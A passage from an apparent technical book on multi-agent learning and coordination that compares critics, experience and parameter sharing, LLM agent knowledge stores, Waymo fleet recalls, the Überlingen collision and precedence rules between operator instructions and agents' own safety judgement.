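*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two expressions above are equal on average once both kinds of critic have converged to the correct values. The centralised critic is better informed, but the local critic's value is the centralised critic's value averaged over everything the teammates might have seen and done. This result is close to the opposite of what earlier work had claimed. The MADDPG paper, which helped make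 centralised critics popular, argued that they make coordinated behaviour easier to learn, and later researchers credited them with steadier training. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues found that nobody had proved these claims.

In the Climb Game, two agents each pick one of three actions. They earn 11 if both pick the first action. If only one does, the pair gets −30 when the other agent picks the second action and 0 when it picks the third. While agent 2 is still choosing at random, the first action is worth an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, to agent 1, while the third has a small positive value. A local learner therefore drifts towards the third action and never discovers the reward of 11.

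A centralised critic quickly learns that the joint first action is worth 11. But agent 1 controls only its own action, and the value that trains its policy still depends on what agent 2 does each time. That value is 11, −30 or 0 with equal probability, so it again averages −6.3. The policy drifts in the same direction as before, but less steadily. A converged local critic gives −6.3 every time, whereas the centralised critic's values have a standard deviation of about 17. Lyu and colleagues proved that, in general, a centralised critic adds variance to the policy's updates.

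Many systems go further and give the critic the true state of the simulator, such as the hiker's actual position. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a critic which uses only the state can push policies in the wrong direction, with no limit on the size of the error, because the state leaves out what the agents know. A drone 100 metres from the hiker will do much better if it has already detected a jacket than if it hasn't, but the positions are identical, so the critic gives both situations the same value and can't reward the drone for looking. The researchers advise against such critics where agents must actively gather information, as in a search. They recommend a critic that takes both the state and the histories, which removes the bias but adds even more variance. They found this trade-off usually worthwhile.

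The experiments found no significant difference between the critics on most popular benchmarks, partly because little is hidden from the agents in those benchmarks. Local critics did better where stable policies mattered.

Despite the theorem, centralised critics have a practical advantage on some tasks. The theorem assumes a fully converged critic, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic, because in practice the critic lags behind policies that keep changing. A centralised critic can also be easier to learn, since it doesn't have to average over unseen teammates. When Zeng and colleagues trained three load-carrying drones with a critic limited to local observations, training collapsed towards the end. Designers have to test for this advantage on each task. Where no simulator is available, Lyu and colleagues recommend local critics as the default.

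### Passing on the surprising experiences

Agents can also keep their own critics and policies and share only their experiences. With neural networks, sharing more data isn't always better, even when the data is accurate, although the bandit result suggests it would be.

*Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024) presents SUPER, a method built on deep Q-learning. Each agent keeps its own store of past experiences, and training repeats three steps. First, every agent acts for a while and adds the results to its store. Second, it sends its most surprising experiences to all the other agents, which add them to their stores. Third, each agent draws a random batch from its store and learns from it. The first and third steps are ordinary deep Q-learning, so the agents share information only in the second.

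The measure of surprise is the gap between what the agent expected and what it got:

$$\delta = \left| r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(h',b) - Q(h,a) \right|$$

The drone from the earlier example valued a flight north at 3.6 and earned 10. With no later reward to add, its surprise is the difference, 6.4. If it had expected 10, the surprise would have been zero and its teammates would have had little to learn from the flight. In the best-performing version of SUPER, an agent compares each new experience with its last 1,500 and shares it only if its surprise ranks high enough, for example in the top tenth.

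The clearest result comes from Pursuit, a game in which agents score only when several of them surround a target from different sides. After 800,000 training steps, agents that shared nothing scored 181.4 and agents with SUPER scored 454.5. SUPER also raised scores in two team games, from −19.0 to 5.5 in Battle and from −719.8 to −506.3 in Adversarial-Pursuit, though these figures come from partway through training, when the gap was wide.

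When the agents in Pursuit shared all their experiences, they ended up performing slightly worse than agents that shared nothing. Sharing a small random sample didn't help much. The best results came from sharing between 1 and 10 per cent of experiences, chosen for how surprising they were.

Simple arithmetic suggests a reason. In a team of ten that shares everything, nine-tenths of each agent's store comes from other agents, and most of it is routine. If they share one experience in ten, the proportion is just under half, and at one in a hundred it is about 8 per cent, so an agent's store still reflects the situations its own policy leads to. In an older method called SEAC, agents learn from all of one another's experience, with a statistical correction for the differences between their policies. SEAC eventually caught up in Pursuit, but only after about 8 million steps.

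SUPER has limits that don't appear in the bandit model. Agents must have the same sensors and actions, because they use each other's experiences unchanged. The sender's surprise is also only a rough guide to what will be useful to the receiver. Gerstgrasser and colleagues think it is a reasonable guide when the agents are alike, but don't expect it to work when they are very different. Faulty readings are also surprising, so a filter of this kind would tend to pass along corrupted data as well as discoveries.

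### One policy for every agent

The most complete form of pooling is parameter sharing, in which every agent runs a copy of the same policy network. Each agent acts on its own observations, but experience from all the agents trains the network. What one drone learns in the north-east corner changes how all four behave at the next update.

Parameter sharing often works very well. In tests by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, it beat SUPER in Adversarial-Pursuit and roughly matched SUPER in Battle. It did much worse in Pursuit, because the agents there have to approach the target from different sides, and a single policy has trouble making identical agents behave differently. Gagliardi and Seminara's crawler had a similar problem when all its suckers shared one table. Giving each agent its position or role as an extra input lets one network produce several behaviours, but the designer has to know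 in advance which differences matter.

Parameter sharing normally requires all the raw experience to reach one place. Federated learning avoids this. A server sends the current model to every agent, each agent trains its copy on its own data, and the agents send back only the new parameters θᵢ. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n_i}{n}\, \theta_i$$

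Here nᵢ is the number of examples agent i trained on, and n is the total. A drone with 300 flights counts three times as much as one with 100. The raw recordings stay on board, so private images aren't shared, and sending the model uses less bandwidth if it is smaller than the recordings.

Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If only one drone in ten has flown over snow, its changes get about a tenth of the weight, and changes from the other nine may pull the average back towards what works over bare ground.

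### Agents that keep learning after deployment

Most of these methods assume that the team learns one task and then stops. Lifelong learning is the study of agents that keep acquiring skills. The argument for pooling is most intuitive here because an agent that meets something new in the field can save the others from learning it from scratch.

In two earlier projects, agents share what they learn without sending raw data. In CoLLA, introduced by Rostami and colleagues in 2018, each agent describes its tasks as combinations of a common set of building blocks. Neighbours compare their versions of the building blocks until they agree, so an agent's work on one task can improve what another agent knows about a related one. In SKILL, a challenge that Ge and colleagues proposed in 2023, agents learn different tasks at the same time. Their agents all have the same large, fixed network and add a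 small module for each new task. They then exchange the modules, each with a summary that helps the receiver recognise when to use it. On 102 image-classification tasks, this divided the work among the agents almost perfectly, and the agents became identical once they had all received every module and summary.

Agents built on language models can share lessons as text without changing their parameters. In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents explore separate copies of the same Minecraft world for 30 game days. At the end of each day, every agent sorted what had happened into private memories, such as the location of its camp, and lessons that might help others. Every two days, a language model merged the lessons into a shared store. It combined different wordings of the same lesson and noted when several agents had confirmed one. When two lessons conflicted,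 it checked whether they applied under different conditions, for example by day and by night. The agents also wrote small programs for tasks such as smelting, and the store passed these on unchanged, with a record of how often each had worked.

Yuan and colleagues ran the experiment ten times in each of several versions, which gives 30 agents per version. Three versions bear on sharing:

| Result after 30 game days | Merged lessons shared | Nothing shared | Raw lessons shared |
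|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that made diamond tools | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Agents that obtained obsidian | 6 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Agents that entered the Nether | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Deaths per agent | 16.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 |

Obsidian and the Nether (a dangerous second dimension) are the hard milestones because each requires a long chain of earlier steps. Sharing seems to have helped agents reach these but to have done almost nothing for survival. But the numbers are small. If all the agents were independent, chance would produce a gap as wide as six against two about a quarter of the time, and agents in the same group are not independent. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs are too few to settle what each component contributes, and they used only one Minecraft world.

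The right-hand column is more informative. Agents that shared their lessons word for word did worse on every milestone than agents that shared nothing. Two of them had the full procedure for making obsidian, followed it for days and still failed. The researchers suggest that many similar reports about the same accident crowd out the rule that would prevent it. Together with the result for SUPER, this is fairly good evidence that the value of pooling depends on selection, at least for agents that can absorb only a limited amount of what they receive.

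The shared store also helped newcomers. Yuan and colleagues gave one group's knowledge to nine new agents that ran on a different language model. Seven of them found diamonds, compared with three of nine agents that started with no stored knowledge, and deaths fell from 25.7 to 19.7 per agent.

*CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a central store to help weak agents. The agents ran on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and worked on five sets of puzzles and text games that often take more than 20 steps. They sent records of their attempts to a stronger model in the cloud, which evaluated each record, discarded those below a confidence threshold, and turned the rest into advice on particular subgoals, such as stacking one block on another. The threshold was higher for lessons from weak agents (0.75) than for those from strong agents (0.60).

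Working alone, the agents solved 3.0 per cent of the tasks. They solved 6.5 per cent with the shared cloud store, and 7.5 per cent when an agent running on the stronger GPT-4 Turbo also contributed its records. Only the second increase isolates what agents gain from each other. The first also reflects the addition of a much more capable model to review the agents' work, which might have helped a single agent too.

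When the weak agents shared through the cloud, the average proportion of subgoals they completed rose from 12.4 to 16.0 per cent. All of the net gain came from one set of puzzles, Blocksworld, where the proportion rose from 6.7 to 32.2 per cent. It fell on three of the other four sets, and the average over those four dropped from 13.8 to 11.9 per cent. With the stronger contributor, the average over the same four sets recovered to 13.9 per cent, about the same as without sharing. Wang and colleagues explain that weak agents rarely succeed, so the reviewer had mostly failures to learn from and wrote longer, less useful advice.

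The bandit model is also misleading because it treats every agent's data as equally good, so adding agents always adds information. In *CoMIC*, it mattered more who contributed. A team of beginners that pools its experience may have a lot of data that contains very little about how to succeed.

### A flight test with shared threat data

Evidence from outside simulators is scarcer, and most of it concerns facts that agents share during a mission. In July 2026, L3Harris (2026) announced a flight test with Shield AI, a fellow American defence company, in which several uncrewed aircraft carried sensors for detecting hostile radio and radar signals. When an aircraft picked up an unknown threat, it analysed the signal and shared the result through a common system called DiSCO. Shield AI's Hivemind software, on board one of the aircraft, used that data to route the following aircraft through a safe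 zone without human input. *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a test of the same combination a few months earlier, in a simulation with real hardware in the loop.

An aircraft that relies only on its own sensors has to come within range of a threat to detect it, but one that receives data from an earlier aircraft can stay away. The test shows that sensing, sharing and rerouting can work together in real flight.

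It shows much less about how well the chain works. The companies' statement does not include the number of aircraft, a comparison with aircraft that shared nothing, or a test with false or outdated threat data, which an opponent would have reason to supply. The aircraft also did not learn in the sense of improving a policy. They updated their picture of one area on one day, and nothing suggests that they would have flown better the next day. For the aircraft that followed, the new route may also have been closer to an instruction than to shared information, since software on another aircraft chose it.

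### One mistake across a fleet

The main objection to pooling applies even when all the data is true. Agents that learn the same things also make the same mistakes.

Suppose training leaves a policy with a 10 per cent chance of being unable to detect hikers under trees. If four drones learn separately and their weaknesses are independent, all four will have this weakness in only one team out of 10,000, compared with one team in ten if they share a policy. The expected number of drones with the weakness is 0.4 in both cases, so pooling doesn't make the average drone worse, but it does mean that when one drone has the weakness, none of the others can compensate for it.

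Pooling does make the weakness less likely in the first place, as its supporters reply, but the shared policy would have to be a thousand times less likely to have it to bring the risk back down to one in 10,000. In the bandit problem, pooling four agents' data only halves the regret. However, separate learners are never really independent. Four drones that trained in the same simulator, with the same cameras, will share many weaknesses even if they never exchange data.

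How much coinciding errors matter depends on the job. When drones search for a lost hiker, one working drone may be enough, so variety among the drones is valuable. With robotaxis, each car's mistake endangers different people, and a good car elsewhere doesn't protect them. The average error rate therefore matters more than whether the errors coincide.

Robotaxis also provide the best-documented example. Waymo runs common driving software on thousands of cars. On 11 April 2026, one of them drove past ramp-closure signs and into a freeway construction zone near Phoenix. This happened five more times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure (The Washington Times, 2026). According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the software had given too much priority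 to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

In November, despite the fix, three more Waymo cars entered a single closure on US Route 101, and California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company said that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything in the closed lanes.

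Seven copies of the same software misread the cones on 18 May for the same reason, which makes this a common-mode failure. Every other copy would have been liable to make the same mistake there. Seven human drivers might also have misread the cones, but probably for different reasons. Whether the fault came from pooled training data or from a rule an engineer wrote makes little difference here, because it spread through the shared software either way.

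The same arrangement spreads corrections. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. By the end of that day, all 3,791 affected cars had an interim update, as Fox Business reported in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The update tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and revised the maps, according to NHTSA (2026), while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. If each car had learned only from its own experience, each would have had to encounter a flooded road before its behaviour changed.

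A shared correction can also fail everywhere. US regulators are investigating whether a Waymo update from late 2025 stopped the cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said the remedy was in place, according to the Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. None of these cases has a control group, so nobody knows how many closures thousands of separately trained cars would have entered. They do show that a shared model's mistakes come in clusters, and that the speed and quality of the repair then matter a great deal.

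A fleet could try to keep some variety by splitting into groups, each with its own policy. Weng and Lee (2026) tested this in simulation in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two agents that cooperate both do well, but each can do better by exploiting the other. All 900 shared one network, which learned from everyone's experience, and the researchers varied how often the agents tried random actions during training.

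The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterward, even though exploration had by then dropped to the same low level in every version. Training remained stable, but the network converged on nearly equal values for cooperation and exploitation. All 900 agents used this one network, which had learned from every agent's random moves, so the damage affected them all.

Splitting the agents into ten groups of 90 weakened the trend. At high levels of exploration, cooperation became somewhat more resilient to harsh payoffs, whereas with one network it kept getting more fragile. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. To locate the point of collapse, Weng and Lee had to use a threshold of 15 per cent cooperation for the groups, compared with 55 per cent for the single network. On this evidence, splitting agents into groups makes them less sensitive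 to exploration but not more cooperative. The game also differs from most teamwork because its players can gain by letting each other down.

Weng and Lee found a better remedy, which was to keep the single network and give each agent two extra inputs, the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed. Cooperation then held steady, and even rose slightly, as exploration increased. Without those inputs, the network probably couldn't tell a neighbour that was experimenting from one that had learned to exploit others. The remedy is easy to apply in a simulator, where the designer sets the level of exploration for everyone, but harder in a fleet that learns on the road.

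## The case for following instructions from outside the team

Four drones searching for a hiker can share all their data and still all fly to the river bank, because each one chooses its destination from the same map. An operator can prevent this with one round of orders that sends drone 1 to the river and the others to the woods, the hills and the road. The orders work even if the drones have different estimates of where the hiker is.

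Drone 3 can follow an order to search the hills even if its own map favours the river. The order is some evidence, since the operator presumably had a reason for it. But if drone 3's own sighting prompted the order, treating the order as confirmation would count the sighting twice.

### Forms of instruction and how agents use them

An operator command comes from a person during the mission. A central planner is a program that collects the team's reports and assigns tasks. A lead agent does the same job, but it belongs to the team and has authority over the other members. In a group of language models, the lead agent typically splits up a problem, hands out the parts and checks the answers. A mission plan loaded before take-off needs no radio link, but nobody can correct it once the drones are out of contact.

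Real systems mix these forms. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026) describe Ukrainian operations in which one operator supervises several drones. The drones divide the tasks among themselves, and the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Fink and Westlake warn that commanders must check the intelligence behind a mission before launch, because there may be little chance to correct it later. Their company, Swarmer, sells software for such drones, so they have a financial interest in the approach.

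A learning agent can use an instruction in three ways:

$$\text{goal: } \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, g) \qquad \text{constraint: } a_i \in C \qquad \text{training signal: } r' = r + \lambda \text{ if the agent obeys}$$

An instruction used as a goal is an extra input g to the policy, alongside the agent's own history. One policy can then follow many instructions, provided the agent has practised with similar ones. An instruction used as a constraint limits the agent to a set C of permitted actions, such as those that keep it above 30 metres near a village, and the agent picks the best of them. An instruction used as a training signal changes the reward, here by adding a bonus λ for obedience.

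The size of the bonus for obeying, λ, determines how strong the agent's contrary evidence must be before it disobeys. In the earlier example, two drones earn 10 for searching different halves of the area and 2 for searching the same half. Suppose the operator orders drone 1 north without knowing that drone 2 is already there, but drone 1 can see it. Obeying earns 2 + λ and disobeying earns 10, so drone 1 learns to obey only if λ is more than 8. With a bonus of 3, it learns to ignore this bad order, but it also learns to ignore a good order whose reasons it cannot see whenever its own estimate favours something else by more than 3. If obedience is a constraint instead, the agent obeys whatever its own estimate, as it would with an unlimited bonus.

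A bad order used as a goal wastes one flight, but the same order used as a training signal changes the policy, so the drone may repeat the mistake long after the operator has withdrawn the order.

### Why a team might want someone in charge

The strongest argument for instructions is that the sender can know things no team member can observe. An operator may know that a storm is due in twenty minutes or that another hiker has gone missing elsewhere. Sending all of this to every drone would take time, and the drones might not have a policy that could use it. An instruction like "Search the road" is short, and the drones can already follow it.

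A single planner can also assign tasks that fit together. If it gives each drone a quarter of the 50-by-50 area, each has 625 cells to inspect, which takes about 125 of its 200 moves. The team covers the whole area and has moves left for second looks. Central planning also needs fewer messages in a large team. If each message has one recipient, 20 drones that all report to one another send 380 messages per round, but the team needs only 40 if each drone reports to a planner and receives one order back. With three drones, both arrangements need six.

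Instructions also make it clearer who is responsible. Under international air traffic rules, a controller is responsible for keeping aircraft apart until a crew leaves its assigned path to follow a collision warning. The controller is responsible again once the crew reports that it has returned to that path or accepts a new one. Responsibility for a collision would be much harder to assign if drones had agreed on their routes among themselves. Reports also pass through one place before they become orders, so someone can check them there before the whole team acts.

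### What a coordinator did for language-model agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, later revised) tested some of these claims on 260 configurations. Each combined one of nine language models, one of six sets of tasks and one of five ways of organising the work. The five were a lone agent, separate agents whose answers were simply joined in a final step, peers that debated, workers under a coordinator, and a hybrid of the last two. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget stayed the same. The table shows relative changes from the lone agent's success rate.

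| Tasks | Lone agent's success rate | Workers under a coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can follow regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third assesses operations, and a coordinator merges their findings. This arrangement raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, which the table lists as a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. The relative gain was 74.5 per cent for peers that debated without a coordinator and 57 per cent for agents that never communicated. Most of the improvement therefore came from using several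 agents, and only a small part from having a coordinator.

The planning tasks were sequential. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. All four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a lone agent on these tasks. The fixed computation budget probably accounts for part of the loss, because every message used computation that could have gone into planning, so teams with a larger budget might lose less.

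The coordinator did catch errors. With it, agents failed to use facts they had already established at a rate of 8.3 per cent, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. Kim and colleagues also report error amplification of 1 for a lone agent, 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. They estimated this figure from records of the agents' work to measure the extra computation that coordination failures caused, so 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Separate agents failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks, 1.18 times the lone agents' rate of 53.4 per cent.

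Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers controlled for other measures, such as efficiency and the number of tools (p = 0.658). It seemed to matter more on tasks that lone agents already did well, but this result was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The analysis had little power to detect an effect, because the researchers used a single amplification figure for each way of organising the agents across all six sets of tasks. The checking reduced some kinds of error but did not improve average performance, as agents under a coordinator succeeded on 46.3 per cent of tasks and lone agents on 46.6 per cent.

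Two further results are evidence against having a clever planner direct simple workers. On web research, capable workers with a weak coordinator did better than weak workers with a capable one, for all three companies' models. Coordination also generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's stronger models may gain even less from a coordinator on tasks like these.

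### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, shows that one crew received opposite instructions from a controller and from its own cockpit equipment.

A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. Both carried the collision avoidance system TCAS, which gets the altitudes of nearby aircraft from their transponders and recalculates every second how close they will come. At that height, it issues a traffic alert about 48 seconds before the closest approach and an order to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory,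 at about 35 seconds. The two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS therefore relies on shared information, although each crew receives its order from an onboard computer.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller begins an order to descend | |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend, which the pilot follows |
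| 29 | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the Boeing was at two o'clock, to their right, when it was at ten o'clock, to their left. Both planes kept descending.

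Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories would have been enough alone. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if the Boeing had not also descended on a TCAS advisory. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the two TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

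The controller was supposed to have the wider view, but had lost much of it. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice Zurich's management had tolerated for years, so the controller was working alone at two screens while also guiding a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning without the controller's knowledge. The main telephone lines were also off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich eleven times.

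Such conflicts were known before the collision. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was nearly ready when the aircraft collided, describes an earlier case in which a controller's instruction contradicted the onboard advisory. In 1997, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had circulated training guidance that advised pilots to follow the advisory in such a case. But ICAO's main operating procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement, and the Tupolev's flight manual gave controllers' instructions the highest priority, so a crew could disobey the advisory and still be following its manual.

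### The rule that followed

In October 2002, BFU recommended requiring pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller says before, during or after the advisory, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO (2003) reports that its council amended the standards for aircraft operators in March 2003 to require policies, procedures and training on collision avoidance. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* currently requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless that would put the aircraft at risk. The captain keeps final responsibility under UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*.

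One reason for putting the onboard system first is that, according to FlightGlobal, a controller's radar picture is updated less quickly and accurately than the data in the cockpit. The Zurich radar refreshed every 12 seconds. The two aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, so they came 4.4 kilometres closer between updates.

The other reason is coordination, which would matter even if the radar were perfect. When one crew gets an advisory to climb, the other has almost certainly got one to descend, so a crew that departs from its advisory can turn the other crew's correct response into a collision. The rule works because each crew knows in advance which source the other will obey.

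The collision-avoidance system still depends on crews obeying it under pressure. Learmount describes a near miss in which a controller ordered the crew of a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before the system advised them to descend. They followed the controller and missed an Airbus by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, found that crews might read some manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory because of what they could see through the window.

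Engineers can also design the onboard system to better handle pilots who disobey it. TCAS could already reverse an advisory when the other aircraft moved the wrong way, but over Überlingen the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, so the conditions for a reversal were never met. A modification that existed at the time would have reversed the advisories, and the aircraft would have stayed apart if the Boeing's crew had complied.

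### Robotaxis that wait for confirmation

The crew over Überlingen would have been safer without the instruction they received. In San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis waited for answers that came too late.

On Saturday 20 December, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request remote confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

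Remote confirmation works well when cars run into difficulties at different times, because a small staff can then serve a large fleet. A power cut gives all the cars the same difficulty at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait ten minutes. Each stopped car may also block others, which then need help.

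The link can also fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offers three explanations as speculation: the cars lost contact, they rejected the advice they received, or Waymo managed the queue badly. Waymo's statement about a backlog fits the third explanation best but doesn't exclude the others. Smith considers what a car does while it waits a basic safety question. A late answer does little harm if the car keeps moving safely or finds a safe place to stop, but any delay creates an obstruction if the car stops in a traffic lane.

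Waymo responded by sharing more information about regional power cuts with its cars, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and would need fewer instructions. But it also relied on an instruction to end the disruption, ordering the fleet to pull over and park so that staff could return the cars to their depots in waves. A single car cannot determine that the whole fleet should leave the streets to make room for emergency vehicles.

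In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage because it could block roads, cut communications and multiply requests for help at the same time.

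### A genuine order and a false position

An agent can follow a correct order exactly and still do the wrong thing if it is wrong about its own position. A drone ordered to search row 12, column 40 uses satellite navigation to find that cell. If a false signal shifts its estimated position by five cells, its 5-by-5 view contains none of the ground the operator wanted inspected. It then reports the assigned cells as empty without having seen them, and the operator uses that report to plan the next orders.

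False signals are harder to notice than jamming. A jammed receiver loses its position and can switch to another way of navigating, such as comparing camera images with a map, but one that picks up a convincing counterfeit keeps giving a position with no sign of trouble. In June 2012, in an authorised test at White Sands, New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent counterfeit GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering on autopilot. The signals made the drone seem to drift upwards, so the autopilot brought it down, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to prevent a crash.

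This is nearly the reverse of Überlingen, where the onboard equipment was right and the controller on the ground lacked vital information. At White Sands the onboard equipment was wrong, and the safety pilot on the ground could tell because the pilot's view of the drone did not depend on GPS. One test with a small drone does not show how often such attacks succeed against better-protected receivers, but it does show that always trusting the agent's own instruments can fail as badly as always trusting the controller.

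### Which source should come first?

Designers could adopt one of three precedence rules. Under "instruction first", the agent obeys unless it physically cannot. Under "local safety first", it acts on its own judgement of danger and follows instructions the rest of the time. The third rule accepts only authenticated instructions, meaning those with proof of who sent them, and only within safety limits that the agent checks for itself:

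$$a_i = \begin{cases} a_{\text{order}} & \text{if the order is authentic and } a_{\text{order}} \in S_i(h_i) \\ \text{the best action in } S_i(h_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Sᵢ(hᵢ) is the set of actions that agent i considers safe, given its own history. The table applies each rule to the cases above and to a forged order.

| Case | Instruction first | Local safety first | Authenticated order within local limits |
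|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Depends on what the other crew does | Both crews follow TCAS and pass safely | Same, because the genuine order breaks the limit |
| San Francisco | Cars wait for an answer | Cars cross, or stop wherever that seems safest | Cars move on if designers count waiting in a traffic lane as unsafe |
| False position | Operator can save the drone, if able to see the error | Drone trusts the false position | Drone may refuse the order that would save it |
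| Forged order | Drone obeys | Drone obeys unless it detects danger | Drone rejects it |

An agent that puts instructions first can perform only as well as the sender's information allows. That information may be 12 seconds old, the sender may be busy with another aircraft, or no message may come at all. Anyone who can imitate the sender can control the agent. The rule is most defensible when the agent's sensors are poor, the sender has an independent view of the situation and there is time to communicate.

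The main weakness of putting local safety first, apart from faulty sensors, is that actions that are safe for each agent can be dangerous for the group. Stopping is usually cautious for one car that is unsure what to do, but hundreds of cars stopping in the same hour may block fire engines. TCAS, the collision avoidance system used on aircraft, avoids this problem only because its units coordinate complementary manoeuvres. Two aircraft that dodged independently could easily dodge the same way.

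The combined rule handles the most cases, but authenticating the sender doesn't show that an instruction is correct. The Zurich controller was who the Tupolev's crew thought, so a signature on the order would have changed nothing. Authentication can also exclude people the agent should obey. During the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic at some junctions with hand signals, which have no digital signature.

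The safety limits are the other difficulty. If they are too wide, they permit the dangerous order, and if too narrow, the agent refuses useful orders whose reasons it cannot see. They also depend on hᵢ, so a false satellite position corrupts the check meant to protect the agent. A second sensor that does not use satellites would help more than a stricter limit.

Aviation keeps its exception narrow. Pilots may leave their assigned path only as far as the advisory requires, and they must return to it promptly once the conflict is over. They must also tell the controller, but over Überlingen the controller did not hear the Boeing crew's report. BFU therefore recommended sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. Robotaxis and drones need something similar for overrides, as well as a rule for how long to wait for an answer and what to do if none comes in that time.

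## Can agents coordinate without sharing information?

Suppose two drones each carry half of a stretcher, so a rescue succeeds only if both reach the hiker. The hiker is equally likely to be at the north or south site, and each drone has time to visit only one. Each drone has a heat sensor that points to the correct site 70 per cent of the time, and the two sensors' errors are independent.

| How the drones choose | Both at the correct site | Only one there | Neither there |
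|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own sensor | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Both always go north | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Both follow drone 1's sensor | 70% | 0% | 30% |

Each drone reaches the correct site on 70 per cent of missions whichever sensor it follows, so drone 2 is no better informed when it follows drone 1. But a mission succeeds only when both drones reach the correct site, and using the same sensor makes them right on the same missions. Even always sending both drones north, which ignores both sensors, does slightly better than letting each drone follow its own.

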